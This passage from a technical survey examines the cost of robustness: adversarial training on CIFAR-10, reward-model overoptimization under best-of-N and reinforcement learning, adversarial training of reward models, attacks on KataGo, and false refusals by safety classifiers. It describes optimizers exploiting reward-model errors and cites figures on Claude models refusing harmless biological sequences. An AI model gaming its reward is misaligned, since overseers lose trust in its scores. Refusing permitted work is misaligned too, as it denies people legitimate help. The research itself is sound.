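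No one has published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained version of the leading CIFAR-10 network. A smaller, ordinarily trained Wide ResNet in the comparison reaches 95.34%, only 1.7 points more than the leading network, but this gap probably understates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the 95.34% comes from a 2016 paper that predates training on generated images. Extra images also improve ordinary training. Raghunathan and colleagues' standard network reached 96.4% with the 500,000 unlabelled images of Carmon and colleagues, 2.7 points above the leading robust network. Measuring the loss directly would require training the leading network's architecture on the same 300 million generated images without an attack.

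Mixing the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network can recover some of the lost standard accuracy. Two RobustBench entries do this. One has 95.19% standard and 69.71% robust accuracy, and the other has 95.23% and 68.06%. Compared with the leading network, they gain about 1.5 points of standard accuracy and lose 4 to 6 points of robust accuracy.

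## From robust classification to proxies under optimization

A search for answers that a reward model scores highly can exploit the model's errors, much as an attacker exploits a classifier's errors. Theorems on learned rewards cover this case directly, unlike those on robust classification, and lead to a different remedy.

### Reward models and two ways of optimizing against them

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ and returns a score $\hat r(x,a)$, which estimates the answer's true value $r(x,a)$. The training data are usually human comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the standard model of such choices, in which a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

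$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

An answer worth one point more therefore wins 73% of the time. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

In best-of-N selection, a language model generates $N$ answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Selection can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely as it is in a single draw, because the answer still has to appear among the $N$ draws.

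Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. As *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes, the objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With $\pi_0$ for the original model's distribution over answers and $\pi$ for the new one, it is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

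where the KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ. The exact solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}$ and rescales the result to sum to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the odds of an answer with score 1 against one with score 0 grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. For best-of-N, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is only 5.9 for $N=1{,}000$.

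### Robust error and error under selection

Let $a_1,\dots,a_N$ be the sampled answers and $\hat a$ the one with the highest score. On average, the reward model overrates the selected answer by

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_N}\big[\hat r(x,\hat a)-r(x,\hat a)\big],\qquad \hat a=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_N\}}\hat r(x,a).$$

Like the robust error, this is an average with a choice inside it. The parts correspond as follows.

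| | Robust error | Error under best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Average over | Labelled examples | Prompts and sampled answers |
| Options | All points in the perturbation set | The N sampled answers |
| Choice | A point with the wrong label, if there is one | The answer with the highest score |
| Quantity averaged | 1 for a wrong label, otherwise 0 | Score minus true value |
| Correct output | The same for every option | Different for each option |

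Unlike an attacker, who maximizes the error itself, best-of-N selects the answer with the highest score. The selected answer's error is therefore at most the largest error among the $N$ answers, and it may be smaller.

What matters to a user is the regret, meaning how much less the selected answer is worth than the best one available. If $a^*$ is the sampled answer with the highest true value, then $\hat r(x,\hat a)\ge\hat r(x,a^*)$, and therefore

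$$r(x,a^*)-r(x,\hat a)\;\le\;\big[\hat r(x,\hat a)-r(x,\hat a)\big]+\big[r(x,a^*)-\hat r(x,a^*)\big].$$

Selection loses value only if the reward model overrates the winner or underrates the best answer. If no score is off by more than 0.1, the regret is at most 0.2. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise gives a bound on best-of-N regret that grows with the reward model's largest error, so a guarantee of this kind requires accuracy on every answer.

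### The accuracy that best-of-N could require

A simple calculation, offered as an illustration and not as a published result, indicates how demanding this can be. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the language model's answers is bad but scores higher than every good answer. Best-of-N fails if at least one of these overrated answers is among the $N$ draws, which has probability

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

| Overrated answers | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
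|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

To keep failures at 5% for $N=1{,}000$, $q$ has to be about 0.005%, roughly 1,000 times lower than without selection. If the error falls in proportion to $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/n$, the rate for ordinary PAC learning in the realizable setting, reaching that $q$ takes about 1,000 times as much training data. If every reward model in the class overrates more than 0.005% of answers, no amount of data is enough. To check with 95% confidence that $q$ is below 0.005%, people would have to examine about 60,000 random answers and find none that the model overrates.

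The calculation is pessimistic. It assumes that every prompt has the same share of overrated answers. If the overrated answers all belonged to one prompt in a thousand and made up 5% of the answers there, the overall share would still be 0.005%, but best-of-1,000 would fail on only 0.1% of prompts. The calculation also uses the PAC rate, which is a worst case.

The assumption that any overrated answer wins is probably the most pessimistic. Suppose instead that true values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the scores add independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.5. The selected answer is then worth 1.38 on average for $N=10$ and 2.90 for $N=1{,}000$, so a longer search still finds better answers. The best of the 1,000 answers is worth 3.24 on average. The average overstatement grows from 0.34 to only 0.72.

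Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, the expected overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log N}$. The bound excludes any error shared by all answers to a prompt, because such an error cannot affect which answer is chosen. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises the bound by a factor of only 1.7.

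However, $v$ can be far larger than the ordinary variance of the errors. An error that is 1 for 0.005% of answers and 0 for the rest has a variance of 0.00005, but its tail requires a $v$ of about 0.05, a thousand times as much. A small average error on a test set does not show which of the two examples is closer to the truth, because that depends on rare large errors that a test set of ordinary size will mostly miss.

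For reinforcement learning, the calculation can be too optimistic. Suppose that 0.005% of answers are overrated with a score of 1 and all the others score 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the exact solution of the objective produces overrated answers 0.7% of the time. With $\beta=0.05$, it produces them 52% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 with the same reward model returns one on 4.9% of prompts.

### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

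Between average and worst-case accuracy lies an intermediate requirement, in which a model has to be right on most perturbations of an input but not on all. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, draw $x'$ at random from the perturbation set and count an example as an error only if more than a share $\rho$ of the draws gets the wrong label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\Pr_{x'\in U(x)}[f(x')\neq y]>\rho\big\}\Big]$$

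At $\rho=0$, this is almost the robust error, since it ignores only sets of points with zero volume.

Allowing a classifier to fail on a small fraction $\rho$ of perturbations can remove most of the loss in accuracy. For two Gaussian classes and ℓ2 perturbations, Robey and colleagues show that the gap between a linear classifier's lowest probabilistic error and its lowest standard error shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ in the dimension $d$ for any fixed $\rho > 0$, whereas the gap need not shrink against a worst-case attacker.

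This is because a random perturbation in high dimensions almost never moves an input far towards the other class. For $d=3{,}072$ and a radius of 1, 99% of random perturbations move an input less than 0.042 in that direction, and all but one in a billion move it less than about 0.11. An attacker who chooses the direction can move it the full distance of 1.

They also prove that the tolerance can reduce the amount of data needed. For any small $\rho_0$, there is a class of classifiers on which full robustness needs on the order of $\log(1/\rho_0)$ examples, while robustness with a tolerance of $\rho_0$ needs only a constant number. Both counts are for learners that minimize the corresponding training error, so a vote over many classifiers might need fewer examples.

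Their training method gave the following results on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. The third column is the share of images for which the model correctly labeled at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Right on 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
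| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistically robust network had the best result against random perturbations and lost almost no standard accuracy, but PGD caused it to misclassify more than 99% of images. PGD follows the gradient, so it found the perturbations that still caused errors even though they were rare.

The safe tolerance for a proxy therefore depends on how the optimizer searches. Best-of-N samples at random, so the formula $1-(1-\rho)^N$ applies again. With a tolerance of 1%, failing answers can make up to 9.6% of selections at $N=10$ and up to 63% at $N=100$. To keep this percentage from growing with $N$, the tolerance has to shrink in proportion to $1/N$. Reinforcement learning is closer to PGD, because the scores of earlier answers influence what it produces next. It still has to find an overrated answer by chance, but after that it produces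 similar answers more often.

### Low average error and high regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how much a reward model with a small average error can lose under optimization. For a given prompt, let $\tau^2$ be its mean squared error over the original language model's answers:

$$\tau^2=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[(\hat r(x,a)-r(x,a))^2\big]$$

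Best-of-N makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely, so the average absolute error of the selected answer is at most $\tau\sqrt N$. The error can grow this fast. Suppose that one answer in $N$ is worthless but scores slightly higher than all the others, which are worth $\Delta$ and are scored correctly. The mean squared error is about $\Delta^2/N$, so $\tau$ is about $\Delta/\sqrt N$ and the bound is about $\Delta$. The $N$ draws include a worthless answer with probability about 63%, and it is then selected, so the average loss is about $0.63\,\Delta$.

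A small $N$ has its own cost, because the sample may contain no good answer. How likely that is depends on the coverage coefficient $C$. For a target policy $\pi^*$, meaning the distribution of answers one would like to have, it is

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right].$$

If the target policy samples from the best 10% of the original model's answers, $C$ is 10. For scores between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N relative to the target policy by a constant times

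$$\frac{C\log(1/\tau)}{N}+\tau\sqrt N .$$

The table gives the two terms for $C=10$ and $\tau=0.01$, ignoring the constant.

| N | Too few good answers | Errors in the scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As $N$ increases, the guarantee improves at first and then deteriorates until it is useless. The best $N$ depends on $C$ and $\tau$, which may differ between prompts and which a developer usually does not know. Even with the best $N$, the regret on some problems is of order $\tau^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while a better algorithm can achieve order $\tau$. When $\tau=0.01$, $\tau^{2/3}$ is about 0.046.

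No algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that every algorithm that uses $\hat r$ to select or generate answers has a regret of at least $\tfrac14\tau\sqrt C$ for some true reward and reward model. For example, if only one answer in 2,500 is excellent, then $C=2{,}500$. With $\tau=0.01$, the lower bound is 0.125, more than twelve times the typical error. The excellent answers are so rare that the reward model can misjudge each of them by 0.5 without $\tau$ rising above 0.01.

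### Data coverage and pessimism

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers and prove that picking the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the reward model is trained on.

In a simpler example, answers A, B and C are worth 1, 0 and −1. The data contain thousands of comparisons between A and B but only one between B and C. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the scores that fit the data best put C as high above B as the model allows, which can be well above A. The system then chooses C, the worst answer. More comparisons between A and B do not help, since they contain no information about C.

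Pessimism avoids this failure by scoring each answer at the low end of the range of values consistent with the data. One comparison is consistent with a very low value for C, so C gets a low score and the rule chooses A. In the problem with four answers, the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ comparisons.

The advantage follows from a short argument. Suppose that the pessimistic score $\underline r(x,a)$ never exceeds the true value, and let $\hat a$ now be the answer with the highest pessimistic score. Then $r(x,\hat a)\ge\underline r(x,\hat a)\ge\underline r(x,a^*)$, so

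$$r(x,a^*)-r(x,\hat a)\;\le\;r(x,a^*)-\underline r(x,a^*).$$

The regret depends only on how much the score underrates the best answer. The scores of bad answers can be very inaccurate, as long as they are too low. Robust classification has no similar tolerance for error, because the classifier has to give the correct label at every point in the perturbation set.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer. They prove that with $n$ comparisons, the pessimistic rule's loss is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's answers. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Reaching a loss of $\eta$ therefore takes on the order of $\Lambda^2d/\eta^2$ comparisons, so halving $\Lambda$ by choosing better comparisons reduces the number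 needed by three quarters.

In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty keeps the language model near answers that it already produced, and Zhu and colleagues regard their theorem as a justification for such penalties. Huang and colleagues are more critical. They cite an earlier result that the KL penalty can fail to achieve the best possible regret, however one sets $\beta$. They replace it with a χ² penalty, for which the optimal policy is

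$$\pi(a\mid x)=\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,a)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. An answer's probability now grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. With scores from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.05$, no answer becomes more than about 20 times as likely as before. Their algorithm produces answers from approximately this distribution by sampling from the original model and randomly rejecting some of the samples. Its regret is of order $\tau\sqrt C$, which matches the lower bound, and generating more samples does not weaken the guarantee. The right value of $\beta$ still depends on $C$ and $\tau$.

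Newer papers differ mainly in how they detect unreliable scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features, then subtract its prediction error from the score. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that this beats ordinary best-of-N by a margin that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward assigned by any model in an ensemble. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible rewards, and derives a single adjusted score from that distribution.

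Ensembles can detect only errors on which their members disagree. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all members share. If every member overrates an answer by 0.3, the scores are the same as if the answer were worth 0.3 more. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a program that checks the answer. Partly shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging. If the errors of ten equally accurate models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent models.

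### What does not carry over from classification

Adversarial training gives every altered image its original label. Reward models cannot reuse labels this way, because changing one digit in a proof can make it worthless, even though rewording the whole proof can leave it just as good. Developers therefore need a new judgement for each altered answer, unless they know that the change does not affect its value. Robust self-training has the same limitation, because it penalises unstable predictions, which is correct only where the true value stays constant. This makes it harder to replace human judgements with unlabelled answers than to replace image labels with unlabelled images.

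The classification theorems also assume a fixed perturbation set. In reinforcement learning, the answers the language model is likely to produce depend on the reward model and change during training. Afrin and Shihab's bound allows each new answer to depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors stay light-tailed regardless of what the search has found. An optimizer that finds a systematic error and keeps exploiting it violates this condition.

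Some theory does allow the correct output to change. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) studies people who respond to a classifier by changing both their features and their true label, as when a loan applicant really becomes more creditworthy. This setting can make learning easier than in ordinary PAC learning, and it favours classifiers that are cautious about positive decisions. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) describes possible connections between this setting and adversarial learning as an open question.

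The $\sqrt d$ gap in the Gaussian model and the equal worst-case PAC rates therefore do not indicate how many comparisons a reward model needs. The results for learned rewards do show that a small average error is not enough, and that the extra data needed depends on the method of optimization. If $\tau^2$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, keeping the best-of-N error bound $\tau\sqrt N$ constant takes $N$ times as much data as without selection. For the pessimistic algorithm of Huang and colleagues, the corresponding factor is $C$, which is about 10 if one answer in ten is good enough, however many answers the algorithm samples.

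## Measured costs of making reward models and other learned systems robust

The theorems on learned rewards show that optimization raises the amount of data a reward model needs, but only experiments can measure the increase. In experiments on reward models, each additional batch of comparisons improved true reward by less than the one before. One adversarial training method tripled the computation without lowering ordinary accuracy. In Go, new attackers beat all three defences researchers tried. Safety filters for language models have a different drawback, since they refuse some harmless requests.

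### True reward as optimization continues

Human judgements are too expensive to use for tracking how the true value of answers changes during optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true value. They took 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model and labelled the answer with the higher gold reward in each pair as better. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimized against them and recorded the gold reward.

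The gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial rise and $\beta$ the later decline. For best-of-N, the peak lies at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and has a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both. The decline takes many samples because the KL divergence grows only as $\log N$. If the gold reward peaked at $N=100$, it would return to its starting level at about 5 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from data up to $N=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $N=60{,}000$.

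One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model selected "A sponge" from ten answers and a description of a tornado from a hundred. The tornado answer had a higher score (0.90 compared with 0.23) but a lower gold reward (−0.34 compared with 0.48).

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. Gao and colleagues varied the reward models' size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and found that $\beta$ fell smoothly as the models grew. In reinforcement learning $\alpha$ hardly changed, so with a smaller $\beta$ the gold reward peaked later and higher. The size of the language model under optimization mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

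More comparisons also raised the gold reward and weakened the decline, although the coefficients did not follow a clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data barely helped. Loss on held-out comparisons, which is 0.693 for guessing, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

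These experiments measure the extra data needed for robustness but show no conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons tended to reach similar gold rewards at $N=1{,}000$, regardless of their size and amount of data. Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak. The models shared an architecture and a data source, so they may have made similar rare errors, which matter most under selection.

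The reward models were trained only on answers from the original, unoptimized language model, so the optimization in the test was always stronger than in training. A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence and had the same effect as stopping earlier, though this may depend on the training settings.

Collecting new comparisons during optimization might help more. If a developer trains a new reward model in each of $k$ equal stages, the fitted curve implies an extra gold reward of $\beta d\log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that the coefficients stay the same in every stage, and did not test it.

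### The return on additional comparisons

True reward also rises and then falls in direct alignment methods, which train the language model itself on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. This result describes the shape of the curve and doesn't measure a data or accuracy cost.

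Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula for the effect of the amount of data. They repeated the gold-reward experiment with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they found the $N$ up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts. This peak reward grew roughly as a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$.

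For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the formula when the labels contained random errors. The exact form is uncertain, but all the evidence points to strongly diminishing returns. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets also covered more prompts, and the experiment does not separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts.

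Aouad and colleagues explain the formula with a simple model in which the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which a share $p$ is relevant to a given prompt, and give no information about any others. A limit $K$ on the KL divergence restricts the gain as well. Together, the two limits mean that the gain over the original language model is at most

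$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If every answer is relevant ($p=1$), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only 37%, from 3.8$\sigma$ to 5.2$\sigma$. The relative increase is larger for smaller $p$.

The formula also suggests how much optimization is useful for a given dataset. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log(pM)$, further optimization adds nothing and risks exploiting errors. For best-of-N, $N$ can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, as the worst-case error bound of Huang and colleagues also implied.

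The assumption of independent values is unrealistic, because a real reward model learns something about answers outside its training set. The main support for the formula is how well it fits. The study measures a data cost but not an accuracy cost. As in the older experiment, the reward models were not trained against an optimizer. Aouad and colleagues also tested an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which gave high-scoring answers more weight within the same 8,192 samples, and found the same growth. Actual reinforcement learning can produce answers that the original model would almost never give, so it may need more data than these results suggest.

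### Adversarial training of reward models

Another way to use extra data is to find answers that the reward model overrates and train on them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method that does this without new human judgements.

1. Train two reward models on the same comparisons in a different order. The first is the target.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce answers that the target scores above the average ordinary answer and the second model scores very low.
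3. Keep only the answers on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
4. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer of above-average score, and label the ordinary answer as the better one.
5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.
6. Repeat the search against the new model. After two rounds, it no longer succeeded.

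In step 2, the second model's score has to count more than the target's. With equal weights, the search often finds good answers to which both models give high but different scores, and its success rate in a test with a gold model fell from 93% to 16%.

The labels in step 4 depend on the assumption that strong disagreement means a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a gold model. Disagreement had almost no relation to quality for ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for answers from the search. Methods that subtract a penalty for disagreement from every score therefore add mostly noise to the scores of ordinary answers.

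They also ran the search against three leading public reward models and asked people to compare the answers it found with ordinary ones. People preferred the ordinary answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs, while the reward models scored the answer found by the search higher. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. If the pairs used for training were of similar quality, up to a fifth of their labels could be wrong or doubtful.

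Bukharin and colleagues then optimized a language model with 8 billion parameters against reward models with and without this training. With Adv-RM, the language model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps, according to other models used as judges. In the gold-reward setting, the best language model optimized with Adv-RM was only slightly better than the best one optimized with an ordinary reward model.

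Ordinary accuracy did not suffer. On RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models, the overall score rose slightly.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Overall | 83.3% | 84.0% |

Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench to choose each model's checkpoint, so the scores may be slightly too high. The small differences do not establish an improvement, but they show no sign of the several-point losses common in image classification.

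Training a reward model and optimizing a language model against it ordinarily took 224 hours of A100 processor time. Two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total to 672 hours, because each round takes as much processor time as the whole ordinary procedure. Adv-RM added only a small number of pairs, and using many more than 1,000 made the final language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the pairs because they are too similar to one another.

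The experiment does not show how robust the reward models would be against a stronger optimizer. The language models in the final test started from the same model as the search and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but they were optimized only for a high score, whereas the search was also optimized for disagreement between reward models. The repeated search in step 6 adapts to each new reward model but, like any ensemble method, misses answers that both models score too highly.

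### Three defences in Go

Go is a harder test because researchers can train new attackers against a finished defence. It is also a favourable setting for robustness, since nobody can exploit a perfect player, so robustness and ordinary strength do not conflict in principle. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but an attacker that loses to amateurs beat one version in 97% of games. The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger that human players easily avoid.

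KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of this attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that this stopped the original attacker, but that the attacker won again after further training. The attacker needed more computation to achieve the same improvement in win rate than it had originally, so it seemed possible that training KataGo this way for much longer would make attacks require too much computation to be practical.

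Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then attacked each finished program with an opponent that had not been used in its training.

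In the table, visits are the number of positions the defended program examines before each move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The last column compares the total computation used to train the attacker with the total used to train the defended program.

| Defence | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
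| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is high because the transformer had far less training than KataGo, not because it was hard to attack. It lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against it before.

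All the defences worked well against attackers used in their training. After KataGo's developer added positions from two new attackers to the training data, those attackers' win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then developed another attacker from an older one using 293 processor-days of computation, less than 1% of the 41,511 used for the May 2024 version of KataGo, yet the new attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

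Longer training on added positions showed little sign of making attacks impractical. At 4,096 visits, the best new attackers won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 version, 65% against its December 2023 version and 75% against its May 2024 version. The attackers were trained differently, so these figures do not show that KataGo became weaker, but they show no clear progress either. More search helped against some attackers. One that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

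In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo against them. Counting both, the defence raised the total computation used to develop KataGo by about 30%.

The nine-round program also became weaker in ordinary play. It lost 66% of games to the undefended version it started from, with 4,096 visits for each side. This is an accuracy cost, but robustness may not have caused it. During the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used only one set of rules and switched off many features of KataGo's usual training, and either change could have reduced the program's strength. Perfect play would be robust, so the loss must come from the training and not from the game.

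No defence in this study achieved robustness, so, unlike the reward-model experiments, the study does not measure how many additional examples robustness requires. Its attackers had an important advantage over those used in training because they adapted to the finished program.

### Model size and adversarial training in language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), from the research organization FAR.AI, compared models of different sizes on classification tasks such as spam detection and found that, without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) describes its own results for three sizes of one language model as in line with this finding.

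In the FAR.AI study, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness through adversarial training, but training them took more computation because a larger model uses more computation on each example. If a model ten times as large needed half as many examples, for instance, training it would still take about five times as much computation.

The study also found that, on the spam task, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to keep the same success rate. This was true for every model size tested, but the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. The study suggests that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues beyond those sizes.

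These results concern data and computation, and do not show that robustness lowers accuracy. The comparison varied the attacker's computation separately from the defender's, so it includes attackers stronger than those used in training.

### False refusals by safety classifiers

Developers also use classifiers to block harmful requests to a language model and harmful answers from it. A stricter classifier is harder to get past, but it usually blocks more harmless requests. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests blocked, measures this loss of accuracy.

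Even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests can matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks every harmful request and 1.5% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it blocks 1,000 harmful ones and about 15,000 harmless ones, so about 15 out of 16 blocked requests are mistakes.

How often a classifier wrongly flags harmless questions depends strongly on the subject. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) became much more robust without refusing a significant amount of ordinary user traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. The average rate over all users can therefore be low even when the rate for specialists is high.

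At a fixed level of robustness, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by running a larger classifier on every request, which takes more computation. The false-positive rates were measured on ordinary exam questions with no attacker involved, while the robustness tests included thousands of hours in which people searched for ways past the classifiers.

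Newer language models also differ widely in how often they refuse to work with harmless scientific material. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often each of three Anthropic Claude models refused to screen a set of biological sequences, some of them toxins.

| Model | Refused for toxins | Refused for harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
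| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

The difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 on toxins is within the margin of error, but Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many harmless sequences. A model can therefore be cautious about toxins without frequently refusing harmless sequences. Nobody tried to disguise the sequences, so the test measures only an accuracy cost, and the rates on this specialized task are weak evidence of how often the models refuse in ordinary use.
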